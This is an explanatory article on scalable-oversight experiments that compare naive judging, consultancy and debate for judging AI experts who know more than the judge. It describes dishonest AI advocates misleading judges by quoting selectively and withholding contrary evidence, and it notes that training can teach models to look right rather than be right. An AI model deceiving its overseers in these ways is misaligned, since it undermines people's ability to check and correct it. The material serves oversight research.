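# Naive Judging, Consultancy, Debate and Interactive Debate: Four Formats for Overseeing AI Experts

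## What problem are the four formats meant to test?

AI safety researchers use four formats to study how a person, or a weaker model, can judge the answers of an AI system that knows more than the judge does. In naive judging, the judge answers alone. In consultancy, one advocate argues for an answer. In debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers, and in interactive debate the judge also questions them while they argue. People or models can fill any of these roles. The experimenters, unlike the judge, know the right answer to every question, so they can measure a format by how often the judge chooses correctly.

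The experiments address a problem called scalable oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and defines it as the question of how to supervise AI systems reliably when they may be more capable than the people or systems evaluating them. The problem is most pressing in training. Developers commonly train language models by having people compare answers and rewarding the ones people prefer, which makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. When they cannot, training rewards whatever looks right to them, and the model may learn to make its answers look right rather than be right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore asks how to get a reliable reward signal when human supervision is scarce, limited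 or less capable than the system. The problem also arises after training, when, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the overseer is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides direct evidence that an argument can be persuasive without being correct. In its conversation experiments, models arguing for false claims were as persuasive as models arguing for true ones when the listener was initially unsure. False claims did relatively worse with people who were already confident of the truth, but an overseer who knows less than the system will be unsure on most questions that matter.

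Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as an answer to this problem in *AI safety via debate*. They suggested training two AI agents against each other in a game where the agents take turns making short statements and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that lying in this game would be harder than refuting a lie, and they regarded this as a question to be settled by experiment.

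### Why the judge cannot see the story

A direct experiment would need a system that outperforms its judge and an independent way of knowing when the system is wrong, and the two are rarely available together. In 2018, machines were also still worse than people at most tasks. Irving and colleagues proposed a substitute in which the advocates have information that the judge lacks and can pass on only a limited amount of it. This gives the advocates an advantage in knowledge rather than in reasoning. In their first experiment, two programs could see a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge saw only the few pixels that the programs chose to reveal.

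*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used short stories instead of pictures and compared all four formats side by side. In its hidden-story design, the advocates read the story but the judge never does. Both this design and consultancy came from experiments that Julian Michael and colleagues published in 2023.

Khan and colleagues give two reasons for hiding the text from the judge. A judge who has the same material as the advocates can work out the answer unaided and disregard the arguments, so the experimenters learn very little about the arguments. Hiding the text also lets them use their most capable model as both judge and advocate, because access to the story is enough to make the advocate the expert.

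Hiding a text from the judge models a gap in knowledge better than a gap in reasoning ability. A judge who hasn't read the text can understand any sentence quoted from it, so a well-chosen quotation supplies the missing information. A gap in reasoning ability may remain even after the judge has seen all the evidence. Irving and colleagues imagine a person checking a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Access to every page would not make that person an expert. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that future models may differ from their supervisors in reasoning ability or some other skill.

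### The stories and the questions

The questions come from *QuALITY*, a reading-comprehension dataset (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Twenty-two hired writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, read texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and wrote ten questions on each, with four answer options per question. Five people then tried each question after seeing the text for 40 seconds, long enough to skim it or search for a keyword, and had five more seconds to answer. The questions that most of them got wrong form a subset called HARD, which holds 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. A second group answered without a time limit, then rated whether each question had a single best answer, how much of the text it required, and which option was the best "distractor", or most tempting wrong answer.

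Khan and colleagues filtered this material further, keeping only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous, and that fewer than half of the timed readers had got right. They then cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the best distractor, so random guessing would be right half the time. Model judges answered sets of 400 and 291 questions. The main test with human judges used only 47, because people remember what they have read and so could not encounter the same story twice.

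All the stories are science fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free texts, and most date from the 1950s to the 1970s. Fiction keeps the judge's general knowledge out of the experiment, because a judge who hasn't read the story may know a lot about economics or medicine but won't know what an invented character did. Few of the human judges are likely to have come across stories this obscure.

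Fiction also makes it easier to argue for a wrong answer, because a long story contains enough quotable sentences to build a plausible case for it. The best distractor is selected as the wrong answer that is easiest to defend this way. By contrast, Khan and colleagues found that models trained towards honesty often conceded when told to defend a false answer in a mathematics or general-knowledge test. A concession gives the judge the right answer and makes any format look effective.

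### How the software verifies quotes

Since the judge cannot read the story, an advocate could invent one. Irving and colleagues had anticipated this problem, arguing that debate works only if the evidence debaters reveal cannot itself be a lie. Debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads, for example, if nobody shows the coin.

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the advocate places tags around any words it quotes from the story. A program then searches the story for the same words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels the quotation verified if it finds an exact match and unverified if even one word differs. The program doesn't check words that the advocate puts in ordinary quotation marks outside the tags, and these count as unverified. Human judges see verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow. Model judges see the labels and are told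 to trust only the verified quotes.

A match establishes only that the quoted words occur in the story, not who speaks them, when, or whether the next sentence retracts them. In one of the sample debates that Khan and colleagues print, the two sides quote from the same conversation and disagree about which character is speaking, which string matching could not settle for the judge.

### The common settings and the four formats

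Every format with an advocate runs for three rounds. A consultant may write up to 300 words per turn and each debater up to 150, so the judge sees at most 900 words of argument in either case. Khan and colleagues set these caps to give judges the same amount of material in each format, and because they had noticed that model judges favour longer arguments. Each debater therefore has 450 words to make a case, half as many as a consultant.

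The two debaters write at the same time within a round, so each sees the other's earlier arguments but not the current one. Each debater is instructed to set out its case in the first round for someone who has not read the story, attack the opponent's argument in the second, and answer the opponent's attack on its own argument in the third. Advocates also have a scratchpad for planning that neither the judge nor the opponent sees. In the main comparison, they drafted sixteen versions of each argument, and a separate model picked the one it rated most persuasive.

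Experimenters assign the answers, and debaters on the right and wrong sides receive the same instructions apart from the answer they must defend. In consultancy the experimenters have the consultant argue for the correct answer in half the cases and the incorrect answer in the other half, an arrangement that *Confirmation bias* (2025) also describes. The judge knows that the consultant may be defending either. (Some later experiments use open roles, in which the advocate chooses its own answer.)

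Khan and colleagues tested human judges on static and interactive versions of both consultancy and debate. In a static version, the final judge only reads a finished transcript, while in an interactive version the judge takes part while the advocates are still arguing. Static consultancy still includes questions, but they come from a model.

| Format | Who argues | Who has the story | Who asks questions | What the judge sees | What it tests |
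|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive judging | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The question and the two answers | How far a judge gets on guesswork and prior knowledge |
| Consultancy | One advocate, for an assigned answer | The consultant | The judge; in the static version, a model | The question, the answers, one side's arguments with marked quotes, and its replies to questions | Whether a judge can get the truth out of a single advocate who may be wrong, a rough stand-in for training on human feedback |
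| Debate | Two advocates, for opposing answers | Both debaters | Nobody | The question, the answers, and both sides' arguments with marked quotes | Whether an opponent's criticism helps the judge |
| Interactive debate | Two advocates, for opposing answers | Both debaters | The judge, between rounds | Everything in a debate, plus the judge's own comments and the replies | Whether the judge's questions add anything to a debate |

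Unlike naive judging, consultancy gives the judge an advocate to question. Ordinary debate adds an opponent but removes the judge's questions, so two things change at once. Consultancy and interactive debate are the closest match, because the judge asks questions in both and the main difference is the opponent.

Khan and colleagues ran the experiments between November 2023 and January 2024. Their advocates were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral. These models are now several generations old. The design of the comparison has aged better than its accuracy figures, which depend on how well those models could argue and judge.

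### One question in all four formats

One of the sample transcripts in the paper by Khan and colleagues is a static debate about who a girl called Teena is and what part she plays in the first two chapters of a story. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie and goes on a hike with him. In the correct answer, they go prospecting, find no trace of radioactivity and eat lunch together. In the wrong one, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. The naive, consultancy and interactive versions below use the same two answers but are invented for illustration.

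A naive judge has only the question and the two answers, and so might choose for reasons unrelated to what happens in the story. The judge might lean towards the isotopes because science fiction of that period often explained its science, or towards the prospecting because a failed search followed by lunch seems an odd thing to make up.

Now suppose the consultant is assigned the wrong answer. It quotes a passage in which Eddie explains what happens to uranium atoms inside a reactor, and tells the judge that he says this on the hike. The software marks the quote as verified because the words are in the story. The judge asks whether Teena was really there to hear the explanation. The consultant replies that she was and quotes more of the lecture. That reply is true, but the judge still doesn't learn that the conversation took place at dinner, with Teena's mother at the table. If the experimenters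 had assigned the other answer, the same consultant would have quoted the passage about sandwiches just as confidently, and the judge has no way of knowing which answer it was assigned.

Debater A opens with lines about the search and the lunch, and Debater B opens with Eddie's explanation of the atoms, which B says took place on the hike. In the second round, A replies that the explanation came in a dinner conversation after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. B, who is writing at the same time and hasn't seen this point, complains that A's opening focused too narrowly on the prospecting and the lunch, and quotes another part of the explanation. By the third round, B has largely given up on the hike and argues that the timing matters less than the fact that Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The human judge chose A with 85% confidence, explaining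 that the talk about isotopes seemed to have happened at dinner. Khan and colleagues chose this transcript as an example of a successful debate, so it doesn't show how often the format works.

In an interactive version, the judge could ask Debater B after the first round for the sentence that places the isotope lesson on the hike. Both debaters would see the request. B has no such sentence and would have to change the subject, while Debater A could quote the mother's question. The judge would then learn the decisive fact in the second round, the same round in which Debater A volunteered it in the real debate.

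## What does the naive judge measure?

Naive judging is a control that measures how many questions the judge gets right without hearing from the AI system, much as the untreated group in a drug trial shows how many patients recover without the drug. The score therefore can't show how well anyone could oversee that system. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call the same arrangement "QA without article" and class it as a baseline for oversight methods to improve on.

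A judge who has never read the story may do better than chance. Some questions can be answered from general knowledge or common sense. Sometimes the wording reveals the answer, for example when the correct option is oddly specific. A model judge may also have seen the story in training, and Khan and colleagues included the naive judge partly to check for this. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) think the stories probably appear in GPT-4's training data, because Project Gutenberg's texts are in the public domain. This does no harm when GPT-4 is a debater, since debaters get the text anyway, but a model judge that remembered the plot would no longer be naive.

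### The floor and the ceiling

Random guessing would score 50% in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Without help, model judges scored about 48% and people scored about 60%. The ceiling is the score of an expert judge, who gets the whole story, and it was 92.5% for a model. The researchers did not run this test with people and took a figure of 89% from the *QuALITY* paper by Pang and colleagues.

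The model's naive score is easier to interpret. It comes from the same 47 questions that people answered in the main test, which gives a sampling error of about seven percentage points, so the model's 48% is within sampling error of the 50% expected from guessing. The experimenters also ran the model judges with the answers in both orders, so a model that always preferred the first answer would score exactly 50%. If the stories did leak into the training data, the question alone wasn't enough to make the model recall them. A transcript full of word-for-word quotations might prompt recall more easily, and the naive score can't rule that out.

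The human scores of 60% for naive judging and 88% for debate come from different questions, and one set may have been harder than the other. Khan and colleagues started the naive test in January 2024, three weeks after the main test began, and used 24 questions that were not in the main test because human judges needed new stories. Their other batches give a rough idea of how much this could matter. With GPT-4 models as debaters, human accuracy in static debate ranged from 86% to 92% across batches, although the prompts and settings also changed. A shift of that size would not close the 28-point gap between naive judging and debate.

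The 24 questions drew 480 judgements, about 20 each, which makes the score look more precise than it is. People tend to share hunches, so a wrong answer that sounds plausible to one judge probably sounds plausible to the others. If every judgement were independent, the standard error would be about two points, and 60% would be clearly above chance. If all the judges agreed on every question, there would be only 24 independent observations, the standard error would be ten points, and 60% would be just one standard error above guessing. The true standard error lies somewhere between two and ten points.

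It would be a little surprising if people could beat chance here, because the questions are hard and the distractors are tempting, so an answer that merely sounds right should be wrong more often than usual. The judges may have noticed subtler cues. Question writers have to make up the wrong answers, and an invented detail may sound generic beside one from the actual plot. Judges who have read much science fiction would also know how such plots tend to go. By January, each judge had worked through more than a hundred of these questions, although after their initial training nobody told them which answers were right.

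People favoured one position on the page more strongly in naive judging than in the other formats. The software put the answers in random order, so this preference couldn't raise their score, but it does look like guessing, as one would expect from judges with little other information.

The 89% ceiling for people may be too high or too low for a single judge. Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each question on a sample of 20 texts, and the readers' majority vote matched the accepted answer on 89.1% of the HARD questions and 97% of the rest. A single judge might score lower, because three readers voting usually do better than one. But a judge might also score higher, because these readers chose among four answers instead of two, and Khan and colleagues used only questions that every untimed reader had got right. Khan and colleagues expect the true ceiling to be higher than 89%,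 and they are probably right, but they did not measure it.

### Performance gap recovered

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much room a format had to improve. Suppose a format lifts the judge from 50% to 60%. If a judge with the text scores 95%, the format has done little, but if that judge scores 62%, it has done almost everything possible. For this reason Khan and colleagues also report the performance gap recovered, a measure they take from a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues on training strong models with weak supervisors:

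performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the format − naive accuracy) ÷ (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

A format that adds nothing scores 0%, and one that helps as much as giving the judge the story scores 100%. The score is negative if the format makes the judge less accurate than with no help. For model judges, debate recovers (75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48), or about 62% of the gap, and consultancy recovers (54 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48), or about 13%.

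These sums may mix two sets of questions. The 48% and the 54% come from the set of 47. Khan and colleagues give 75.6% and 92.5% as a pair in a passage that covers both this set and a larger one of 400, and they don't say which set the pair comes from. The choice of set barely affects the answer for debate, because they report a figure of 60% on the 400 questions.

The following table shows other ways the result depends on the floor and the ceiling. Two rows use the scores that Khan and colleagues report, and the others change one number.

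| Judge | Naive score | Expert score | Debate recovers | Consultancy recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, as reported | 48% | 92.5% | 62% | 13% |
| Model, if the floor were exactly chance | 50% | 92.5% | 60% | 9% |
| Human, as reported | 60% | 89% | 97% | 62% |
| Human, if the ceiling were 95% | 60% | 95% | 80% | 51% |
| Human, if the ceiling were 100% | 60% | 100% | 70% | 45% |
| Human, if the floor were exactly chance | 50% | 89% | 97% | 72% |

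With human judges, debate seems to recover nearly the whole gap, but much of that comes from a ceiling that is probably too low. The table also has two entries of 62%, which represent 18 points of accuracy for consultancy with human judges but almost 28 for debate with model judges.

The measure becomes unreliable when the floor and the ceiling are close together, because the formula divides by the distance between them. *BoolQ*, one of the datasets Kenton and colleagues used, pairs questions with short articles that the judge may not need. Suppose a judge scores 80% without the article and 84% with it. A format that scores 82% then recovers half the gap, while one that scores 79% recovers minus 25%. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions for each task. With that sample size, an accuracy of 82% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is most of the four-point gap, so they could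 hardly distinguish a useful format from a harmful one.

The share of the gap recovered can also fall while accuracy holds steady. Khan and colleagues found that, in consultancy, stronger model judges recovered less of the gap than weaker ones. The stronger judges were about as accurate with a consultant as the weaker ones, but they scored higher when they had the story, so the same accuracy amounted to a smaller share.

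### Three ways to set the floor

Khan and colleagues ran naive judging as a separate test. This works well for model judges, because the same model can answer a question alone and then again after a debate, with no memory of the first attempt. With human judges, the experimenter has to change either the questions or the people, and then can't be sure that the format alone caused a difference in results.

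Michael and colleagues avoided this by having each judge read the question and the two answers, then put a probability on each answer before hearing from the debaters. Each judge is compared with their own earlier opinion on the same question, so it doesn't matter whether one batch was harder than another. Before the debates, the judges had very little idea which answer was right. Their probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%.

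Those beliefs are hard to reconcile with a naive score of 60%. If the judges were well calibrated, they were right 55% of the time when they gave an answer a 55% chance. Even if every judge was also as confident as these ranges allow, and the judges in the remaining 3% of debates were certain and correct, they would have picked the right answer only about 57% of the time. The 24 questions in the later study may have been easier to guess, or the 60% may be partly luck. People may also know slightly more than they admit. Michael and colleagues scored judges on the final probability they gave, so judges were not penalized for starting at 50%. The software that Khan and colleagues used did not accept 50%, so every judge had to pick a side and act on even a faint hunch.

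Asking the judge for probabilities beforehand can also affect the debate, because the debaters in this study could see them. A separate naive test avoids that problem.

Kenton and colleagues give the naive judge a question and two answers to choose from, whether the question is about a hidden story or a mathematics problem. The judge can only guess about a story it can't see. When nothing is hidden, as with the mathematics problem, the judge has the same information as the debaters and can try to solve the problem itself, which researchers call direct question answering. The naive score then reflects the judge's own ability to reason.

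The naive judge's score is much harder to beat when nothing is hidden from the judge. A judge who can't see the story starts near 50%, and almost any relevant quotation adds information. A judge who has already worked through the problem gains only if the advocates point out something it missed, and an advocate with a clever argument for the wrong answer may talk it out of a correct solution. When Khan and colleagues first tried debate on datasets with nothing hidden, GPT-4 already scored above 70% on its own, so debate had less room to raise its accuracy and more room to lower it than if it had started near 50%.

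The floor also depends on how the judge is prompted. Kenton and colleagues gave their judges no worked examples. In their early trials, Khan and colleagues used a stronger baseline, comparing debate with the best of several ways of prompting a single model, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The choice of wrong answer matters too. Kenton and colleagues picked one at random instead of using the most tempting option, so their judges may have found some wrong answers easy to dismiss without help.

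Kenton and colleagues suspect that training gives direct question answering a further advantage. Developers usually test models by asking them questions, and users mostly ask questions too, so models get far more practice at answering than at judging debates. Some of the difference between the two scores may therefore reflect the judge's unfamiliarity with debate. Even so, Kenton and colleagues think a significant improvement over the judge's unaided score would be strong evidence for debate, and they did not find one consistently.

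A judge's success rate at solving a task isn't always comparable with the accuracy of its verdicts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge has to decide whether a stronger model's solution to a programming or logic problem is correct. When the judges tried to solve the problems themselves, their success rates ranged from 12.5% to 65.2%. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate, on *ARC-AGI-2*, a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver must reproduce a hidden grid exactly. A judge that can't produce the right grid may still be able to spot a wrong one, and tossing a coin would give the right verdict half the time. The researchers therefore use the solve rate only to show how difficult the task is. Their nearest equivalent to a naive judge sees the problem and the proposed solution, but no arguments for or against it.

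A judge may have high accuracy without being able to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles. If its proposed solutions were correct at that rate, a judge that approved every one would be right 62.5% of the time without checking anything. The researchers instead use macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two scores. The judge that approves everything scores about 77% on correct solutions and 0% on incorrect ones, for an average of about 38%.

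## How does consultancy work, and how can a single advocate mislead the judge?

In consultancy, the judge must decide whether a single advocate, the consultant, is defending the right answer or the wrong one. The experimenters assign each half the time, and the judge knows these odds but not which case applies. For human judges, Khan and colleagues drew the assignment at random for each consultancy. If they had given each judge an equal mix instead, a judge who had sided with the first few consultants might have expected the rest to be wrong. Model judges have no memory of earlier consultancies, so the experimenters could run each question twice, once for each answer.

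The consultant and the judge then take turns. Before each statement, the consultant model receives the rules, its assigned answer and the conversation so far. Khan and colleagues also had it repeat its assigned answer and the instruction not to concede in a private scratchpad. One small change to the wording of the prompt led it to concede on a further 3% of the questions.

After reading a statement, the judge types a question or comment and waits 30 to 60 seconds for the reply. With three rounds, the judge can do this only twice, because the verdict follows the third statement. The judge then gives a probability for each answer, in steps of five points up to 95%, and writes an explanation. Michael and colleagues instead let the judge decide when to stop, but deducted a little from the judge's score for each extra round. When people played the consultant, these sessions lasted four rounds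 on average.

### How the accuracy score works

Michael and colleagues call a consultant honest when it defends the correct answer and dishonest when it defends the wrong one, although both have the same goal of winning the judge over. Khan and colleagues work out the judge's accuracy separately for the two cases and take the average:

consultancy accuracy = ½ × (accuracy with honest consultants + accuracy with dishonest consultants)

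This formula gives honest and dishonest consultants equal weight even when a judge randomly gets more of one than the other. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time with honest consultants and 45% of the time with dishonest ones, and gets eight honest consultants and four dishonest ones. Pooling all twelve verdicts would give an expected score of 78%, while the formula gives 70%.

Even the average can hide a serious weakness. All the numbers in this table are invented:

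| Judge | Accuracy with honest consultants | Accuracy with dishonest consultants | Consultancy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the consultant | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Trusting | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Even-handed | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always disagrees with the consultant | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The trusting judge and the even-handed judge have the same score, but the trusting judge accepts 55% of wrong answers, compared with 30% for the even-handed judge. An experimenter who tested the trusting judge only with honest consultants would report 95% accuracy and not learn that dishonest consultants usually succeed.

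In experiments, judges have sometimes been more accurate with honest consultants and sometimes with dishonest ones. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 74% of consultancies with human consultants, but that dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones. With GPT-4 as the consultant, overall accuracy was 80%, but judges did better when it was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was a poor liar, and that judges who caught it in a clumsy lie could tell its answer was wrong. An honest consultant gives no such clear signal, so the judge is left with some doubt.

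Since the judge either accepts the consultant's answer or rejects it, the same score can be written another way:

consultancy accuracy = 50% + ½ × (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

The trusting judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones, a difference of 40 percentage points, so its accuracy is again 70%. In Khan and colleagues' tests, model judges were 54% accurate, which implies that they accepted correct answers only about 8 points more often than wrong ones. Human judges were 78% accurate, which implies a gap of 56 points.

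### A worst case of training on human feedback

The difference between those two acceptance rates matters when developers train a model on human approval. If people accept wrong answers nearly as often as correct ones, the model receives nearly as much reward for wrong answers.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as "a worst-case variant" of this kind of training. In both, a person who lacks the relevant knowledge deals with a single expert whose answers may be unreliable. Developers don't normally tell a model to defend a falsehood, but training may teach it to mislead people, for example by agreeing with whatever they seem to believe. Consultancy makes the deception deliberate so that experimenters can measure how well the judge copes with it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* finds the same structure when an ordinary user questions a model's answer.

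Consultancy also makes the expert wrong more often than a real system might be. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and the two invented judges from the table check its answers. The trusting judge, who is easier to fool, would be right 90% of the time and the even-handed judge only 70%, because there are so few wrong answers to catch. Assigning the wrong answer half the time prevents the more easily fooled judge from scoring better and gives the judge the same even odds as in a debate.

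### Missing evidence and withheld evidence look the same

The software can detect an invented quotation but not an omission. Khan and colleagues found that dishonest consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would have proved it wrong. The judge can ask for evidence on the other side, but a dishonest consultant can reply that there isn't any, which an honest consultant may truthfully say too.

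Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little the judge learns from that reply. Suppose an honest consultant shows no contrary evidence 95% of the time. The figure is below 100% because a story may contain a passage that seems to support the wrong answer. Suppose also that a dishonest consultant manages to show none 80% of the time. If the judge starts with a 50% belief that the consultant is honest and then sees no contrary evidence, the new belief is:

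(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 0.475 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 54%

Asking the right question has barely helped the judge. It helps much more when contrary evidence does turn up, because the judge's belief in the consultant then falls to 20%, but with these numbers that happens in only one consultancy in eight.

The result depends mainly on how well the dishonest consultant hides contrary evidence. In the next table, which also uses invented numbers, the honest consultant still shows no contrary evidence 95% of the time. The last column gives the accuracy of a judge who rejects the consultant's answer only when contrary evidence appears.

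| How often a dishonest consultant shows no contrary evidence | Judge's belief that the consultant is honest, after seeing none | Consultancy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 77.5% |
| 60% | 61% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 54% | 57.5% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 49% | 47.5% |

Asking again may not help much, because a consultant who has hidden a passage once will probably hide it again. The judge therefore learns much less from the later refusals than from the first. If each request were instead an independent test with the odds from the worked example, five requests that turned up nothing would raise the judge's belief to 70%.

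Michael and colleagues give an example of a consultancy in which the judge suspects they are being misled and still gets the answer wrong. The question is why a Soviet spy called Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. He is setting them up as scapegoats, but the consultant, who is human here, has to argue that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans. The consultant has a good quote to support this. Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

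The judge reasons that something in the story must support the scapegoat answer, and asks what a dishonest advocate would quote for it. The consultant appears to cooperate by quoting a passage about the Cubans' arrest, but runs out of quote space partway through and adds that the scapegoat answer would be hard to defend. A few lines later in the story, the Cubans claim that a fat little Russian has framed them. The judge never asks for those lines, and instead requests a plot summary, then the story's opening, then its ending. After the consultant's eleven statements, the judge gives the wrong answer a 60% chance and remarks that the consultant could be hiding evidence. In a debate on the same question, the opponent quoted the line about the Russian straight away.

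### How often judges fail to get the evidence

Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts from their main test with human judges, reading the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story for each. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies, or roughly 100 cases. In 74% of these, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 14%, the judge too readily believed a dishonest consultant who had offered no plausible evidence. In 11%, the judge misread or overlooked something, and in 13%, an honest consultant chose its quotes badly. Some verdicts had more than one cause, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

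Most of these judges had seen real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer and nothing that contradicted it, so they were not simply gullible. Telling them to be more sceptical might have prevented some of the errors, but it would also have led them to reject honest consultants more often.

The 74% combines interactive consultancies with static ones, in which GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions, so it does not measure human questioning alone. The researchers also had the story and the correct answer, which makes it easier to see which passage a judge should have asked for. Michael and colleagues also found this problem with human consultants, in 52% of wrong verdicts, but that was only about 13 cases out of 25.

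The consultant's own arguments also help mislead the judge. In a separate test with model judges, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo advocates use quotes alone, arguments alone, or both. In consultancy and debate, judges were much more accurate with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together, and accuracy fell when the advocates had no quotes. A genuine quotation seems to mislead judges more when a consultant can explain what it supposedly means.

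Having the same model judge a consultancy several times and taking the majority verdict does not help either. When Khan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy fell by up to half a percentage point. This would be expected if the transcript lacks the decisive passage, because every vote then rests on the same incomplete evidence.

### What the questioner has to do

The judge has to find a passage without having read the story or knowing whether the passage exists. Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions where participants discussed how to do this, and much of their advice is about how to phrase a request. If the judge asks for evidence in favour of the other answer, the consultant can easily reply that the story contains none. That reply is harder to give when the judge asks for evidence *against* the other answer. The judge can also invent a plausible version of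 events in which the other answer is true and challenge the consultant to disprove it. This makes any consultant search harder for evidence, and may lead a dishonest one to contradict itself.

Judges also need to notice gaps in what the consultant has quoted. In this study, the judge's screen listed the quotes in the order they appear in the story. The participants recommended asking the consultant to extend particular quotes, or to quote from parts of the story it hadn't yet covered. Extending a quote would probably have exposed Pashkov's scheme, because the Cubans' complaint comes so soon after the arrest. They also recommended asking for the beginning and end of the story, but this revealed nothing useful in the Pashkov case.

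The participants warned judges not to trust a consultant merely because it engages with their questions, since a dishonest one may only seem to give them what they want. They suggested this tactic to dishonest consultants, especially once the judge had become suspicious, as an alternative to flatly denying that any contrary evidence existed. They also advised judges to hide their frustration.

Some judges seem much better than others at resisting a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found that judges' accuracy varied widely when the consultant was dishonest, and much less when it was honest. Part of this variation must be luck, because each judge faced only about eleven dishonest consultants in the main test.

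Model judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues extended consultancies to as many as six rounds, with GPT-4-Turbo asking the questions. The researchers suspect that the extra questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. Honest consultants became less persuasive, but dishonest ones must have lost even more persuasiveness, because overall accuracy rose.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a stricter approach, in which only successful checks count as evidence, not the consultant's explanations. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all 20 requirements for avoiding conflicts. If the schedule breaks at least one, an organizer who checks a requirement at random has at least a one-in-twenty chance of finding a problem, whatever the model argues. The organizer therefore knows how strongly a successful check supports the claim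 and can keep checking until a false claim would very probably have failed.

Random checks would work poorly when the judge can't see the story. Michael and colleagues let a consultant quote up to 500 characters per round, or 1.8% of an average story. A judge who requested a random block of that length would have roughly a 2% chance of finding one particular short passage, and about a 7% chance over four requests. Guessing where the damaging passage is may improve those odds, but the judge can't calculate by how much, and so can't tell how much weight to give a search that finds nothing.

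## How does two-debater debate work, and does an opponent help?

In consultancy, the judge depends on a single advocate for evidence against that advocate's own answer. Debate adds an opponent who has read the same story and can win by presenting that evidence. The judge no longer has to guess which passage to ask for, but must choose between two advocates who are both arguing to win.

### A static debate, step by step

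Khan and colleagues give two copies of the same model opposing answers to defend. According to the prompt, debaters earn points for verified quotes, new arguments and exposing a misleading quote from the opponent, and lose points for repetition and unverified quotes. The prompt also contains a ready-made reply in which the debater confirms which answer it will defend. Adding this reply made one of the models, Claude 2.1, concede less often.

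The debater then plans its argument in the private scratchpad, following the instructions for that round. Without these instructions, debaters often repeated themselves or added to their own case instead of attacking their opponent's.

A program checks the quotes in all sixteen drafts, each about 100 words long. GPT-4-Turbo, this time without access to the story, then rates how strongly each draft supports the debater's answer. The opponent's argument for that round doesn't exist yet, so the rating model compares each draft with a stand-in that just asserts the opposite answer. The draft with the highest rating goes into the transcript.

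After three rounds, the judge reads the transcript. A human judge gives a probability and an explanation, as in consultancy. A model judge reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each side, then names an answer. The debaters' prompts leave out the opponent's name and the letters A and B, so the experimenters can show the judge the debate in both orders without rewriting it.

### Why the turns are simultaneous and the prompts match

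In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, the debaters take turns, which can favour whoever speaks last. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the honest program won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second, with six pixels revealed. When the dishonest program didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest program won 67.4% moving first and 81.5% moving second. With an advantage like that, a judge's accuracy would depend partly on which side went last.

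Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous statements as one remedy, though they warned that the game might become noisier or harder to learn. Debaters also have to wait until the next round to reply to each other, so neither can answer a claim that first appears in the final round.

Both debaters get the same prompt so that differences in prompting don't reveal which one is wrong. Khan and colleagues tried giving the debater with the wrong answer some tips on deception. Judges became more accurate, but usually because that debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer. Even if such admissions raised accuracy to 100%, the format would be useless in practice because nobody would know which debater should get the tips. Different prompts might also lead the debaters to write in subtly different ways, which would give the judge a clue unrelated to the evidence.

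For the same reason, Khan and colleagues chose prompts by the debaters' win rate, averaged over both sides, and not by judge accuracy. A prompt that makes debaters concede raises accuracy but lowers their win rate.

Even with matching prompts, the debaters can usually tell which side is right, because each has the whole story and a model that reads it usually picks the correct answer.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

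Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false account consistent with everything the opponent might reveal, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction.

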